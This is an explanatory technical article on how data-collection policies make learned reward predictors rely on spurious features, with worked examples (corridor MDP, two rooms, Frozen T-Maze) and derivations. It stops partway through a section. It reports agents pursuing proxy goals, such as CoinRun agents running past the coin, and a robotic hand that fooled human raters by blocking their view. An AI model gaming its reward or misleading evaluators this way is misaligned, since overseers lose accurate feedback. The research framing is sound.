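# How Data-Collection Policies Create Spurious Correlations in Learned Reward Predictors

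## Reward predictors, exploration policies and spurious features

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for reward, so engineers fit a statistical model to examples and use its estimates instead. This model, called a reward predictor, estimates the reward of a state, an action or a whole sequence of events. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the outputs of a language model, a reward predictor learns to predict their judgements, and further training steers the language model toward outputs with high predicted reward.

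A reward predictor learns from examples gathered by a data-collection policy, the rule for choosing actions that took the agent through some situations and kept it away from others. If a feature happened to accompany reward in the situations the agent reached but did not help produce it, the predictor may still come to depend on that feature. The predictor appears accurate until the agent reaches a situation where the feature no longer accompanies reward.

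### States, policies and visits

Suppose a person has just moved to a town and wants good coffee on the way to work. Her *state* is where she stands and what she can see from there. Her *actions* are to walk on, to turn a corner, or to go in and order. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "follow Station Street and enter the first open café". The *reward* is how good the cup is, say from 0 to 10, and a *trajectory* is one morning's walk from her door to her desk. The *visitation distribution* is how often her policy brings her to each state. Over twenty mornings, she might have eighteen cups at the station, two at the market and none by the canal. If she took a different route through the same town, the distribution would be different.

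The formal version is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. It usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function, and it learns about them only from the states its policy has led it to.

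### Two ways to fit a reward predictor

After a few weeks the newcomer can look through a café window and guess how good the coffee will be. Her guess is a reward predictor. If she wrote down a score for every cup, she could fit it by *regression*, which means choosing the predictor whose estimates lie closest to the observed scores. The usual measure of closeness is the average squared error,

$$L(\hat r)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\big(r(s)-\hat r(s)\big)^2,$$

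where $r(s)$ is the reward she observed in state $s$, $\hat r(s)$ is the estimate, and $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of her visits that policy $\pi$ spent in that state. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, use a loss of this kind, averaged over the histories that a given policy generates.

The policy enters $L$ through the weight $d^{\pi}(s)$. An error in a state that the policy never reaches adds nothing to $L$. An error of one point in a state that makes up one visit in a thousand adds 0.001 to the average, as much as an error of about 0.03 in every state. A fitting procedure that minimises $L$ will therefore leave the one-point error in place if removing it would mean an error larger than about 0.03 in every state.

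People are often bad at giving scores and better at saying which of two things they prefer. The other way of fitting therefore starts from *pairwise preferences*. In the procedure of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. To turn such answers into a reward estimate one needs an assumption about how reward produces preference, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply it to whole trajectories. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_B$ to trajectory $\tau_A$ is then

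$$\Pr(B\text{ over }A)=\frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_B)}+e^{r(\tau_A)}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ adds up the rewards of all the steps in trajectory $\tau$.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains where the exponentials come from. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any real value. Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable.

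Dividing through by the numerator shows that the probability depends only on the difference $r(\tau_B)-r(\tau_A)$. With a difference of 0, the person is equally likely to prefer either clip. With a difference of 1, they prefer $\tau_B$ about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two ratings used to estimate who will win. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A feature that adds an equal amount to the reward of both clips also cancels out, so a comparison can separate two features only if the clips differ in them.

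It is unclear whether regression on ratings or training on preferences gives better reward predictors, at least for language models. The two methods need different labels, so *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preference labels to a dataset that already had ratings, which let researchers compare the methods on the same material. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between them in models of about 70 billion parameters. Using the paired datasets, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression did much better across the models it covered, although the datasets did not match exactly because the preference data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. The choice of method matters less for spurious correlations than it may seem, because both methods fit whatever examples they get and neither adds the missing ones.

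In RLHF, too, a policy produces the examples. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) model data collection as sampling an example from the current model, $x_i\sim\pi_\theta$, and then obtaining a person's noisy feedback on it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the whole loop for game-like tasks. The current policy, initially random, records segments of behaviour. A labeller compares randomly chosen pairs, the engineers fit the predictor, the policy trains on the predicted reward, and the new policy records the next batch. Casper and colleagues write that the samples would ideally resemble what the system will meet in use, with extra examples of kinds that are difficult for the predictor, but that in practice the conversations users supply may not match any particular distribution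 well.

### The rooster and the sunrise

Volodin and colleagues introduce spurious correlation with the example of a rooster. Someone hears it crow before every sunrise and comes to rely on the crow to predict when the Sun will rise. She then moves to a place without roosters, where the Sun still rises.

The rooster's crow is a *spurious feature* because it accompanies the outcome in the collected data but does not determine it. The position of the Sun relative to the Earth is a *robust feature* because its relation to sunrise holds wherever she goes, even if she can only measure it badly. Suppose her instrument is wrong one morning in ten and the village rooster has never missed a day. The rooster is then the better predictor on village mornings, and trusting it would be a good use of her data.

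A state where the crow and the Sun disagree, such as a dawn out of earshot of the rooster or a crow at midnight, can expose the crow as a spurious feature. Such states are *decisive states* because their outcomes reveal which feature matters. An ordinary village dawn, when the rooster crows and the Sun rises, fits both explanations, so observing a thousand more would not help distinguish them.

She can wait for a decisive state or bring one about. An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable to a chosen value and so breaks the variable's usual link to its causes. Moving away and waking the rooster with a lamp at midnight are both interventions. Deng and colleagues explain the notation that causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere association, uses to distinguish observing a value from forcing it. $P(Y\mid X=x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases in which $X$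 happened to equal $x$, while $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ is its probability when somebody has forced $X$ to equal $x$. Sunrise is almost certain to follow soon after a crow in the village, but forcing the rooster to crow doesn't make sunrise any more likely.

### Why acting is not enough

Deng and colleagues argue that a reinforcement-learning agent can learn spurious correlations even though it intervenes by acting, unlike a program that only studies records of what others did. An agent that learns from its own behaviour does get data about the effects of its actions, $p(r\mid s,do(a))$, but it sets only the action. The other features of the state keep their usual causes, and the agent sees them in the combinations that occur in the states its policy reaches.

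Their example is a recommendation system that freely chooses which items to show, so it does learn what happens when it shows them. But if the items that people click in training nearly always have clickbait wording too, the system can still learn a policy that depends on the wording, and it will choose badly once that pairing changes. The newcomer is in the same position. Suppose good coffee in her town comes from cafés that roast their own beans, and on Station Street those cafés all have a chalkboard outside. She can choose which café to enter but not which cafés have chalkboards, so however much she orders on Station Street, she can't tell whether the roasting or the chalkboard accounts for the good coffee.

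The pattern in this example came from the street, but an agent's own behaviour can also produce one. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*: two variables correlate because the policy influences both. Someone who always turns on the light when she enters a room will find it on whenever she leaves, so she may start flipping the switch on her way out without looking. *Breaking Habits* (2025) also distinguishes correlations that the agent helps to create from the more widely studied kind that it finds in its environment.

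Acting at random does not reliably prevent spurious correlations. A random policy will, in principle, eventually visit every state, but it will rarely reach those that require a long run of consistent choices. Volodin and colleagues place the decisive state of their main example at the end of such a run.

### Three faults that look alike

At least three different faults can make an agent pursue the wrong thing, and the literature uses their names interchangeably. An experiment with the video game CoinRun helps to distinguish them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game, in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places,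 the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

That is a *correct reward with a policy that learned the wrong goal*, or goal misgeneralization. The reward function was correct throughout, and would have given 0 for reaching an end wall with no coin there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports a starker case. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner took the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though the agent's observations included the negative rewards it was receiving.

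An agent can also run past the coin when it is trained on a learned reward instead of the game's score. Suppose engineers fit a reward predictor to recordings of play in the original levels. Even if every label is correct, the predictor may associate high reward with the end wall. An agent that maximises this estimate then runs past the coin as before, but the fault is now a *wrong reward predictor*. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward has low error on test data but yields poor behaviour when a policy is optimised for it. The test error can be low because the test examples come from the same levels as the training examples and contain no more decisive states. Optimising the policy makes matters worse because it pushes the agent toward states that the data did not represent. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data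 used to build a model and the data it receives in use, and here the predictor's own errors influence which new states the agent reaches.

Finally, a designer might have written "10 points for reaching the right-hand end" by hand, believing this came to the same thing. In that case the *designer specified the reward wrongly*, and the error did not come from learning.

All three agents make the same run, so to tell their faults apart one has to check what reward each agent's reward function gives at an end wall with no coin. If it gives 0, the policy is at fault. If it gives 10, the reward function is at fault, and the remedy depends on how it was made. True labels from such levels could have changed the output of a fitted predictor, but a hand-written rule isn't fitted to labels, so somebody has to rewrite it.

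Published usage is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for an imperfect proxy and "goal misgeneralisation" for a wrong lesson learned from training data. A wrong reward predictor fits both categories, because it gives the policy an imperfect proxy and has itself learned a wrong lesson from its training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" for the fault discussed here, in which a learned reward is a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward. Tien and colleagues keep the three separate, which is more useful for working out what data can repair.

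Some cases are hard to classify as either misspecified rewards or spurious correlations. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of moving toward it. The reward predictor learned from labels that were themselves wrong, and more labels of the same sort would only have reinforced the error. This seems closer to a misspecified reward than to a spurious correlation. The coin game is also hard to classify, because Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy from the one that drove its movements.

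This distinction determines which remedies carry over. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training levels where pursuing a proxy goal and pursuing the true goal lead to different results. These levels are similar to decisive states. They prove that when such levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can still count as nearly optimal, and they propose using an adversary to seek out such levels. This remedy assumes a reliable reward signal in the levels the adversary finds, which a reward predictor fitted without those levels cannot be trusted to provide.

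### When the policy decides

Suppose the labels are correct and the predictor has access to both features, though perhaps with noise in the robust one. When does the data-collection policy determine which feature the predictor uses?

If the policy never reaches a decisive state, the data cannot distinguish between the features, and the model will probably rely on whichever is easier to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a reward fitted to preference data is underdetermined outside the data's coverage, meaning the states that the data represent well. If the policy reaches decisive states very often, relying on the spurious feature produces large errors in the fit, and a capable enough model will drop it. Most real data lie between these extremes, with decisive states present but rare. Which feature the model relies on then depends on how rare those states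 are compared with how noisy the robust feature is. In a world with two features, one can work this out exactly.

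## Theory: a two-feature example solved exactly

Volodin and colleagues describe a small decision process with one robust feature, one spurious feature and a decisive state that is hard to reach by accident. They derive the exact weight that a fitted reward predictor puts on each feature, for any data-collection policy.

### The near state and the far state

The agent starts in state $s_A$ and always has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. From $s_A$, $a_2$ leads straight to state $s_C$, and $a_1$ leads into a corridor of $n$ states. Inside the corridor, $a_1$ moves the agent one state forward and $a_2$ returns it to $s_A$. State $s_B$ is at the far end, so the agent reaches it only by choosing $a_1$ $n+1$ times in a row, once in $s_A$ and once in each corridor state. Leaving $s_B$ or $s_C$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other transitions give a reward of 0.

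The reward predictor's only inputs are two features, both of which are 0 everywhere except in $s_B$ and $s_C$. The robust feature, $f_1$, is 1 in both of these states, but with probability $p$ noise changes it to 0. The spurious feature, $f_2$, has no noise and is 1 in $s_C$ and 0 in $s_B$. The decisive state is $s_B$, because it is the only state where the two features differ in the absence of noise.

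In the newcomer's town, $s_C$ is the café on the corner, which roasts its own beans and has a chalkboard outside. The state $s_B$ is a café by the canal, which she reaches only by making many correct turns. It also roasts its own beans but has no chalkboard. Feature $f_1$ is whether she sees the roasting machine through the window, which she sometimes fails to do even when it is there, and $f_2$ is whether there is a chalkboard.

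Let $q$ be the share of rewards that the agent collects in $s_B$. A uniformly random policy takes each action half the time. Each time it stands in $s_A$, it goes to $s_C$ with probability $1/2$ and completes the whole corridor with probability $1/2^{n+1}$. Otherwise it ends up back in $s_A$ and starts again. The failed attempts don't affect the proportion between the two successes, so

$$q=\frac{1/2^{n+1}}{1/2+1/2^{n+1}}=\frac{1}{2^n+1}.$$

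With $n=10$ the random policy collects one reward in 1,025 from $s_B$.

An agent that always takes $a_1$ has $q=1$ and needs eleven moves to reach $s_B$. An agent that takes $a_1$ in $s_A$ but acts at random in the corridor never enters $s_C$, so it also has $q=1$ if its episodes can run long enough. Volodin and colleagues estimate this agent's chance of reaching $s_B$ to be on the order of $1/2^n$, which is correct for a single attempt. The agent needs 3,070 moves on average to reach $s_B$, while the fully random agent reaches one of the two rewarded states after about four. An agent can therefore collect decisive data by acting at random in the corridor, but it has to pass up the easy reward for a long time.

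### Minimising the loss

The predictor is linear:

$$\hat r=w_1f_1+w_2f_2.$$

The predictor has no constant term because both features are 0 in the unrewarded states, where a constant would only add error. (If the data contained only rewarded states, a constant of 1 would fit them perfectly and the features would be irrelevant.) Without a constant, the predictor makes no error in unrewarded states, so the loss below is an average over rewarded states only.

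In $s_B$, $f_2$ reads 0 and only $f_1$ can contribute. With probability $1-p$ the prediction is $w_1$. With probability $p$ it is 0, and the squared error is 1. In $s_C$ the prediction is $w_1+w_2$ when $f_1$ reads correctly and $w_2$ when it does not. The expected losses are

$$L_B=(1-p)(1-w_1)^2+p,$$
$$L_C=(1-p)(1-w_1-w_2)^2+p(1-w_2)^2,$$

and the average over the data is $L=qL_B+(1-q)L_C$.

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero gives $w_2=1-(1-p)w_1$, so the spurious feature makes up whatever the robust one leaves missing on average in $s_C$. Substituting this into the other derivative leaves

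$$q(1-w_1)=(1-q)\,p\,w_1.$$

The left side is the benefit of raising $w_1$ a little, which comes from $s_B$, where the prediction falls short by $1-w_1$. The right side is the cost, which comes from $s_C$. There $f_2$ alone would predict perfectly, and any weight on $f_1$ brings in its noise. Solving for the weights and putting them back into $L$ gives

$$w_1=\frac{q}{p+q-pq},\qquad w_2=\frac{p}{p+q-pq},\qquad L_{\min}=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

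The ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ is $q/p$, so the predictor relies more on the feature that fails less often in the data. The robust feature $f_1$ fails when it is misread, which happens with frequency $p$, and $f_2$ fails whenever the agent is in $s_B$, which happens with frequency $q$. The weight on $f_1$ relative to $f_2$ therefore falls when $f_1$ is noisier or when the agent is in $s_B$ less often.

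### Numbers

The table gives the fit to random-policy data when $f_1$ misreads one time in twenty ($p=0.05$).

| Corridor length $n$ | Share of rewards from $s_B$ | $w_1$ (robust) | $w_2$ (spurious) | Mean loss | Loss in $s_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.028 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.012 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.019 | 0.98 | 0.00096 | 0.96 |

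The spurious feature overtakes the robust one between $n=4$ and $n=5$, where $q$ falls below $p$. This agrees with Volodin and colleagues' rule that a predictor trained on random data relies on $f_1$ only when $n$ is well below $\log(1/p)$.

As the corridor gets longer, the mean loss falls and the loss in $s_B$ rises. Someone who checked only the mean loss on random-policy data would conclude that the longest corridor had produced the best predictor. For that corridor, the predictor estimates a reward of 0.019 in $s_B$ when $f_1$ is correct and 0 when it isn't, although the true reward is always 1. Its loss in $s_C$ is about 0.00002. Only one in 1,025 rewards was collected in $s_B$, yet these rewards account for roughly 98% of the mean loss, and fitting the predictor does not remove that error.

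The fitted weights minimize the mean squared loss. A predictor that used $f_1$ alone, with weight 1, would have a loss of 0.05 in both states, about 52 times the fitted predictor's mean loss. It would miss one reward in twenty in either state, while the fitted predictor misses about one in a thousand overall, with nearly all of its misses in the same state.

For $w_1$ to reach 0.9 with this amount of noise, $s_B$ must supply about 31% of the rewards in the data, over 300 times its share under the random policy. For $w_1$ to reach 0.99, the share must be about 83%. Running the random policy for longer does not help, because $q$ is a proportion and $s_B$ would still supply one in 1,025 rewards. A better sensor would help, but with the random policy's data, it could misread only about once in 9,200 readings for $w_1$ to reach 0.9.

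### When random data are enough

If $f_1$ never misreads, $p$ is 0 and the formulas give $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$ and zero loss for every positive $q$. With unlimited data, drawing one reward in 1,025 from $s_B$ therefore works as well as drawing one in two. Any weight on $f_2$ makes the prediction wrong in one of the two states, and dropping $f_2$ adds no loss because $f_1$ is already exact. If $q$ is also 0, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly. A later section covers how many visits to $s_B$ a finite dataset needs.

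Volodin and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one model predicts perfectly under every policy, every other model makes some error, and the learner always finds the model with the lowest loss. Then, in the limit, the learner finds the perfect model when trained on data from a uniformly random policy.

The proof treats the random policy as a random choice among all the fixed policies the agent could have followed. The loss on random data is therefore an average of the losses on each fixed policy's data. A perfect model has zero loss on all of them, so the learner must also find a model whose average loss is zero. Losses cannot be negative, so this model has zero loss on the data of every policy with a positive chance of being chosen. A model that fits random data perfectly therefore fits every policy's data, however unlikely the policy. Volodin and colleagues note that the result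 covers deterministic environments where the learner sees the full state and has a separate feature for each state.

The proof depends on the loss being exactly zero. Once the best achievable loss is positive, a model can lower its average loss by doing better in common states and worse in rare ones. This happens in the corridor as soon as $p$ is positive. When $f_1$ misreads in $s_B$, both features read 0, as they do in the corridor, but the reward is 1, so no function of the two features can predict both rewards correctly.

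### How much is due to the linear form

Some of the error in the example comes from the linear form and would disappear with a more flexible predictor. A predictor that could assign a separate value to each combination of readings would, with enough data, learn a reward of 1 for $f_1=1$, $f_2=0$, however rare that combination was, because it occurs only in $s_B$. A linear predictor cannot express the rule it needs, "reward if either feature reads 1", because weights of 1 on each feature would predict 2 in $s_C$. Adding a third feature, $f_1f_2$, with a weight of $-1$ solves the problem. The loss in $s_B$ then falls from 0.96 to 0.05 and the mean loss to about 0.00005. Volodin and colleagues add combined features of this kind in the grid-world experiments covered in a later section.

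In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study least squares when no available model is exactly right but at least one is close to the truth everywhere. Even with infinite data, least squares can select a different model that is perfect on most of the data and badly wrong in a rare region. If that region becomes common when the model is used, the error grows in proportion to how much more common it has become. They call this *misspecification amplification*. The corridor is an example. A predictor with both weights at two thirds would be off by one third for every combination in which some feature reads 1, but least squares selects weights that are almost exact in $s_C$ and off by 0.98 in $s_B$.

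When the true relation is among the available models, the error caused by a shift in the data shrinks as the dataset grows. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that in this case ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable, matches the best worst-case performance of any method.

A large neural network, which can express almost any relation, would escape the problem in the corridor as described, but only because $f_1$ never gives a false alarm. Suppose $f_1$ also reads 1 by mistake in one unrewarded state in twenty. The random agent passes through about four unrewarded states for every reward, which makes about 0.2 false alarms per episode, against 0.0009 correct readings in $s_B$. When $f_1$ reads 1 and $f_2$ reads 0, the probability of reward is then about 0.005. A fully flexible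 predictor with unlimited data would learn this value, which is correct for the random agent, but the correct value for an agent that walks straight to $s_B$ is 0.63.

So noise alone can make the best predictor depend on the policy. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, make the general point that the best prediction depends on the mix of cases when a model is given noisy measurements of the variables that determine the outcome, but not when it is given exact ones. In their example, a student's knowledge determines her entrance-exam score, and a model predicts the score from noisy evidence of that knowledge. Even with infinite data, least squares moves weight from the noisy evidence to the student's group if the groups differ in average knowledge. As they added noise to real data on crime rates, law students and school pupils, the weight on group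 membership grew wherever the groups had different averages.

The algebra finds the exact minimum, while the procedure that Volodin and colleagues use in practice also penalises large weights and then discards small ones. It would probably discard $f_1$'s weight of 0.019, removing the robust feature from the model.

### When the features hide the state

In a second example from Volodin and colleagues, neither a flexible predictor nor an exact sensor helps. The agent's first action takes it into one of two identical-looking rooms, each leading to a different exit. The predictor must predict the next exit from the agent's current observation alone.

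Someone who boards one of two identical trains has the same difficulty. If she looks only at the carriage, her best guess about the destination depends on how often she takes each train. Let $\rho$ be the share of episodes in which the policy chooses the left room. The predictor gives a score $w_L$ to the left exit and $w_R$ to the right one, and its expected squared error is

$$L=\rho\big[(1-w_L)^2+w_R^2\big]+(1-\rho)\big[w_L^2+(1-w_R)^2\big].$$

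The loss reaches its minimum, $2\rho(1-\rho)$, at $w_L=\rho$ and $w_R=1-\rho$. The best predictor therefore reproduces the policy's own behavior, and more data only make the estimate of that behavior more precise.

The loss is highest, at 0.5, for a policy that picks the rooms equally often. It falls to 0 for a policy that always goes left, but the predictor fitted to that policy's data has a loss of 2 when the agent always goes right. Visiting $s_B$ more often in the corridor lets the predictor learn something that holds everywhere, but no mixture of visits does that here because the predictor has no memory of one earlier action. A model that used the last two steps instead of one would predict the exit perfectly under every policy.

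### The smallest loss under the worst policy

If different policies lead to different models, one needs a rule for saying which model is correct. Volodin and colleagues choose the model $G$ whose loss is smallest under the policy $\pi$ that is worst for it:

$$G^*=\arg\min_G\,\max_\pi\,L_\pi(G).$$

This is a *minimax* definition because it minimises a maximum. They compare it to scientific practice, where a causal claim should hold up no matter which experiment someone runs.

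In the corridor, a policy can make $q$ anything from 0 to 1, so the worst-case loss is the larger of $L_B$ and $L_C$. A predictor that uses only $f_2$ has a loss of 1 under the policy that always takes $a_1$. The minimum of $L_B$ is $p$, reached only at $w_1=1$, so the minimax rule puts full weight on the robust feature. It also allows some weight on the spurious feature, because any $w_2$ between 0 and $2p$ keeps $L_C$ at or below $p$ and leaves the worst-case loss unchanged.

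For the two rooms, the minimax rule gives $w_L=w_R=1/2$, with a loss of 1/2 under every policy. These weights are a hedge and are not evidence of what causes what. The rule protects against a change of policy in both examples, but it finds a robust feature only if the features include one.

The minimax predictor with $w_2=0$ is less accurate in the common case. Its loss on the random policy's data is 0.05, when 0.00096 was achievable. That extra error isn't worth accepting if nobody will ever go to $s_B$. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that dropping a spurious feature can raise a linear model's error even when the remaining features are free of noise, and derives the conditions under which it does. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proposes a compromise that balances accuracy on data like the training data against robustness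 to interventions.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates another defect of worst-case loss with two sources of numbers. One always yields 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that yields 0 or 1. If the only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, minimising worst-case loss selects 0.6. The coin is so variable that it gives the higher loss for either estimate, and 0.6 is closer to the coin's average of 0.5, even though 0.6 is far from 0.1. Agarwal and Zhang propose subtracting from each loss the lowest loss that any candidate could achieve on the same source, then minimising the worst excess, which selects 0.3. They also construct a case in which minimising worst-case loss leads to the more sensible choice.

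In the corridor, the worst-excess rule gives $w_1=1/(1+\sqrt p)$ and $w_2=\sqrt p$, or 0.82 and 0.22 when $p=0.05$. The loss is about 0.032 in $s_C$ and 0.082 in $s_B$. Compared with a predictor that relies on $f_1$ alone, this one does better in the near state and somewhat worse in the far state. Ordinary least squares would give the same weights if about 18% of the rewards in the data came from $s_B$. These weights seem a more reasonable target than $w_1=1$ for someone who does not know where the agent will go.

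### Which policies count

How demanding a worst case is depends on the set of policies it covers. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) considers every environment that changes the distribution of the input variables, however strongly, without changing how they produce the outcome or acting on the outcome directly. Among linear predictors, the one that uses the causal variables with their true coefficients has the smallest worst-case squared error across those environments. This result assumes that the learner observes the causal variables, so it doesn't strictly cover a noisy reading like $f_1$, but the reasoning is similar. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) adds that in a linear setting the causal solution is minimax if the interventions can vary the inputs without limit in every direction.

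In the corridor, suppose the available policies collect at most a share $q_{\max}$ of their rewards in $s_B$. With the least-squares weights for any $q$, the loss is higher in $s_B$ than in $s_C$, so it is highest on the available policy that visits $s_B$ most. The minimax predictor is therefore the least-squares fit to that policy's data. If that policy is the random one, the minimax rule gives $w_1=0.019$ again. Volodin and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they replace the set of all policies with a finite sequence of them, and most of their method consists of rewarding the agent for finding policies on which the current model predicts badly.

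Agarwal and Zhang give an application to reward predictors that are used for many candidate policies but trained on data from only one policy. For each candidate, they weight each data point by the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the collecting policy's probability of taking it. In the corridor, a visit to $s_B$ would count 1,025 times in judging a predictor for an agent that always takes $a_1$. These weights can correct for a state being rare in the data, but only if the data include at least one visit to it.

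Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same limit when training policies with a correct reward. In their maze tasks, agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels pursued the proxy goal unless levels that separated it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the mix in two tasks, or about 1% in the third. Training usually needed a smaller share of these levels when an adversary searched for levels where the agent lost the most reward. An adversary that could only replay levels from the original mix became less effective as the separating levels became rarer. One that could edit levels succeeded even when the original mix contained no separating levels, provided its edits could create them.

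## Theory: how a settled policy makes a needed variable look redundant

In the corridor, an agent acting at random almost never reached the decisive state, while an agent that always took $a_1$ reached it every time. Suau and colleagues describe a maze with the opposite pattern, where a random agent often ends up in decisive states and an agent that has learned the task well stops visiting them.

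### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent starts at the left end of a small grid and sees a signal that is either green or purple. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, -1 for reaching the other goal, and -0.1 for each step. It always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only in the starting cell. It can remember earlier observations.

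At first the agent has to remember the signal all the way to the goals. After training, it moves up from the start when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then takes the shortest path to the matching goal. An agent on the upper path must have seen green, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. Other shortest paths exist, but the agent can forget the signal only if its paths for the two colours do not overlap.

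Suau and colleagues test agents in a "frozen" version of the maze, where a patch of ice pushes the agent from the upper path to the lower one or back. An agent that has forgotten the signal then heads for the wrong goal. A later section covers how often trained agents did so.

These agents receive the true reward, and their policies come to ignore the signal. But the definitions below are partly about predicting reward, so they also apply to a reward predictor that engineers fit to a trained agent's records.

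### What a representation can leave out

A state in this maze is the whole history of actions, locations and signals. A *state representation* $\Phi$ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest, so it treats states that match on the kept variables as the same. If it keeps only the current location, it cannot distinguish an agent that reached the green goal after a green signal from one that reached it after a purple signal.

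A representation is *Markov* if the dropped variables would not help to predict the reward or the next step, whatever the state and action. In symbols, for all states $s$ and $s'$ and all actions $a$,

$$R(s,a)=R(\Phi(s),a),\qquad \sum_{s''\in\{s'\}^{\Phi}}T(s''\mid s,a)=\Pr(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $\{s'\}^{\Phi}$ is the set of states that $\Phi$ does not distinguish from $s'$. Keeping the signal and the current location satisfies both conditions. It is also *minimal*, because dropping either variable breaks them. With location alone, the reward at the green goal could be 1 or −1.

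A representation is *$\pi$-Markov* if the same two conditions hold for the states that policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. For the trained agent's policy, location alone is enough from the first move onward. Suau and colleagues prove that if one policy takes only some of the actions another policy takes, it never needs more variables than the other, and sometimes needs fewer. A policy that never leaves the starting cell needs none, because the reward is always the same.

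### Finding the agent at a goal and putting it there

Suau and colleagues say that a policy *confounds* a representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next step. The left side is the reward when the policy itself has brought about the values that $\Phi$ keeps. On the right, somebody has set those values by force, and every state that shares them counts, including states the policy never visits.

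Suppose the representation keeps only location, and the agent is at the green goal. Ignoring the step cost, the left side is $+1$ under the trained policy, because an agent following that policy goes there only after a green signal. Suau and colleagues write the right side as $\pm1$, because an agent placed there may have seen either colour.

The right side becomes a single number if one averages over the signals. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give the *adjustment formula* for this. One finds the average reward at the green goal separately for each signal, then weights each by how common the signal is overall. If the two colours are equally common,

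$$\tfrac12(+1)+\tfrac12(-1)=0.$$

The $-1$ in this sum comes from the rules of the maze. It cannot be estimated from the trained agent's records, because they contain no arrival at the green goal after a purple signal. An equivalent form of the formula divides by the probability of reaching the location given the signal, which is zero here.

Few trained agents are perfect, so suppose the agent goes to the wrong goal in some fraction of episodes, regardless of which signal it saw. The table shows the effect on the best reward predictor that uses only location.

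| Share of arrivals at the wrong goal | Predicted reward at the green goal | Mean squared error | Squared error when the signal was purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random agent) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.92 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 4 |

For the random agent, the predicted reward agrees with the forced value of 0, so the policy does not confound the reward at the goal. As the agent improves, the prediction moves away from 0 and the mean squared error falls. The signal has no noise, so a predictor that also stored and used it could be exactly right in every row. Storing the signal would therefore remove all of the remaining error, which is 0.04 at a 1% failure rate and 0 for a perfect agent.

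### The policy as a common cause

The colour of the correct goal determines the reward at the end of the maze. It also determines the signal, which determines the trained agent's first move and, through that move, its later locations. Location and reward therefore have a common cause. In causal inference, a *backdoor path* is a connection that runs from a variable back to one of its causes and then on to the outcome.

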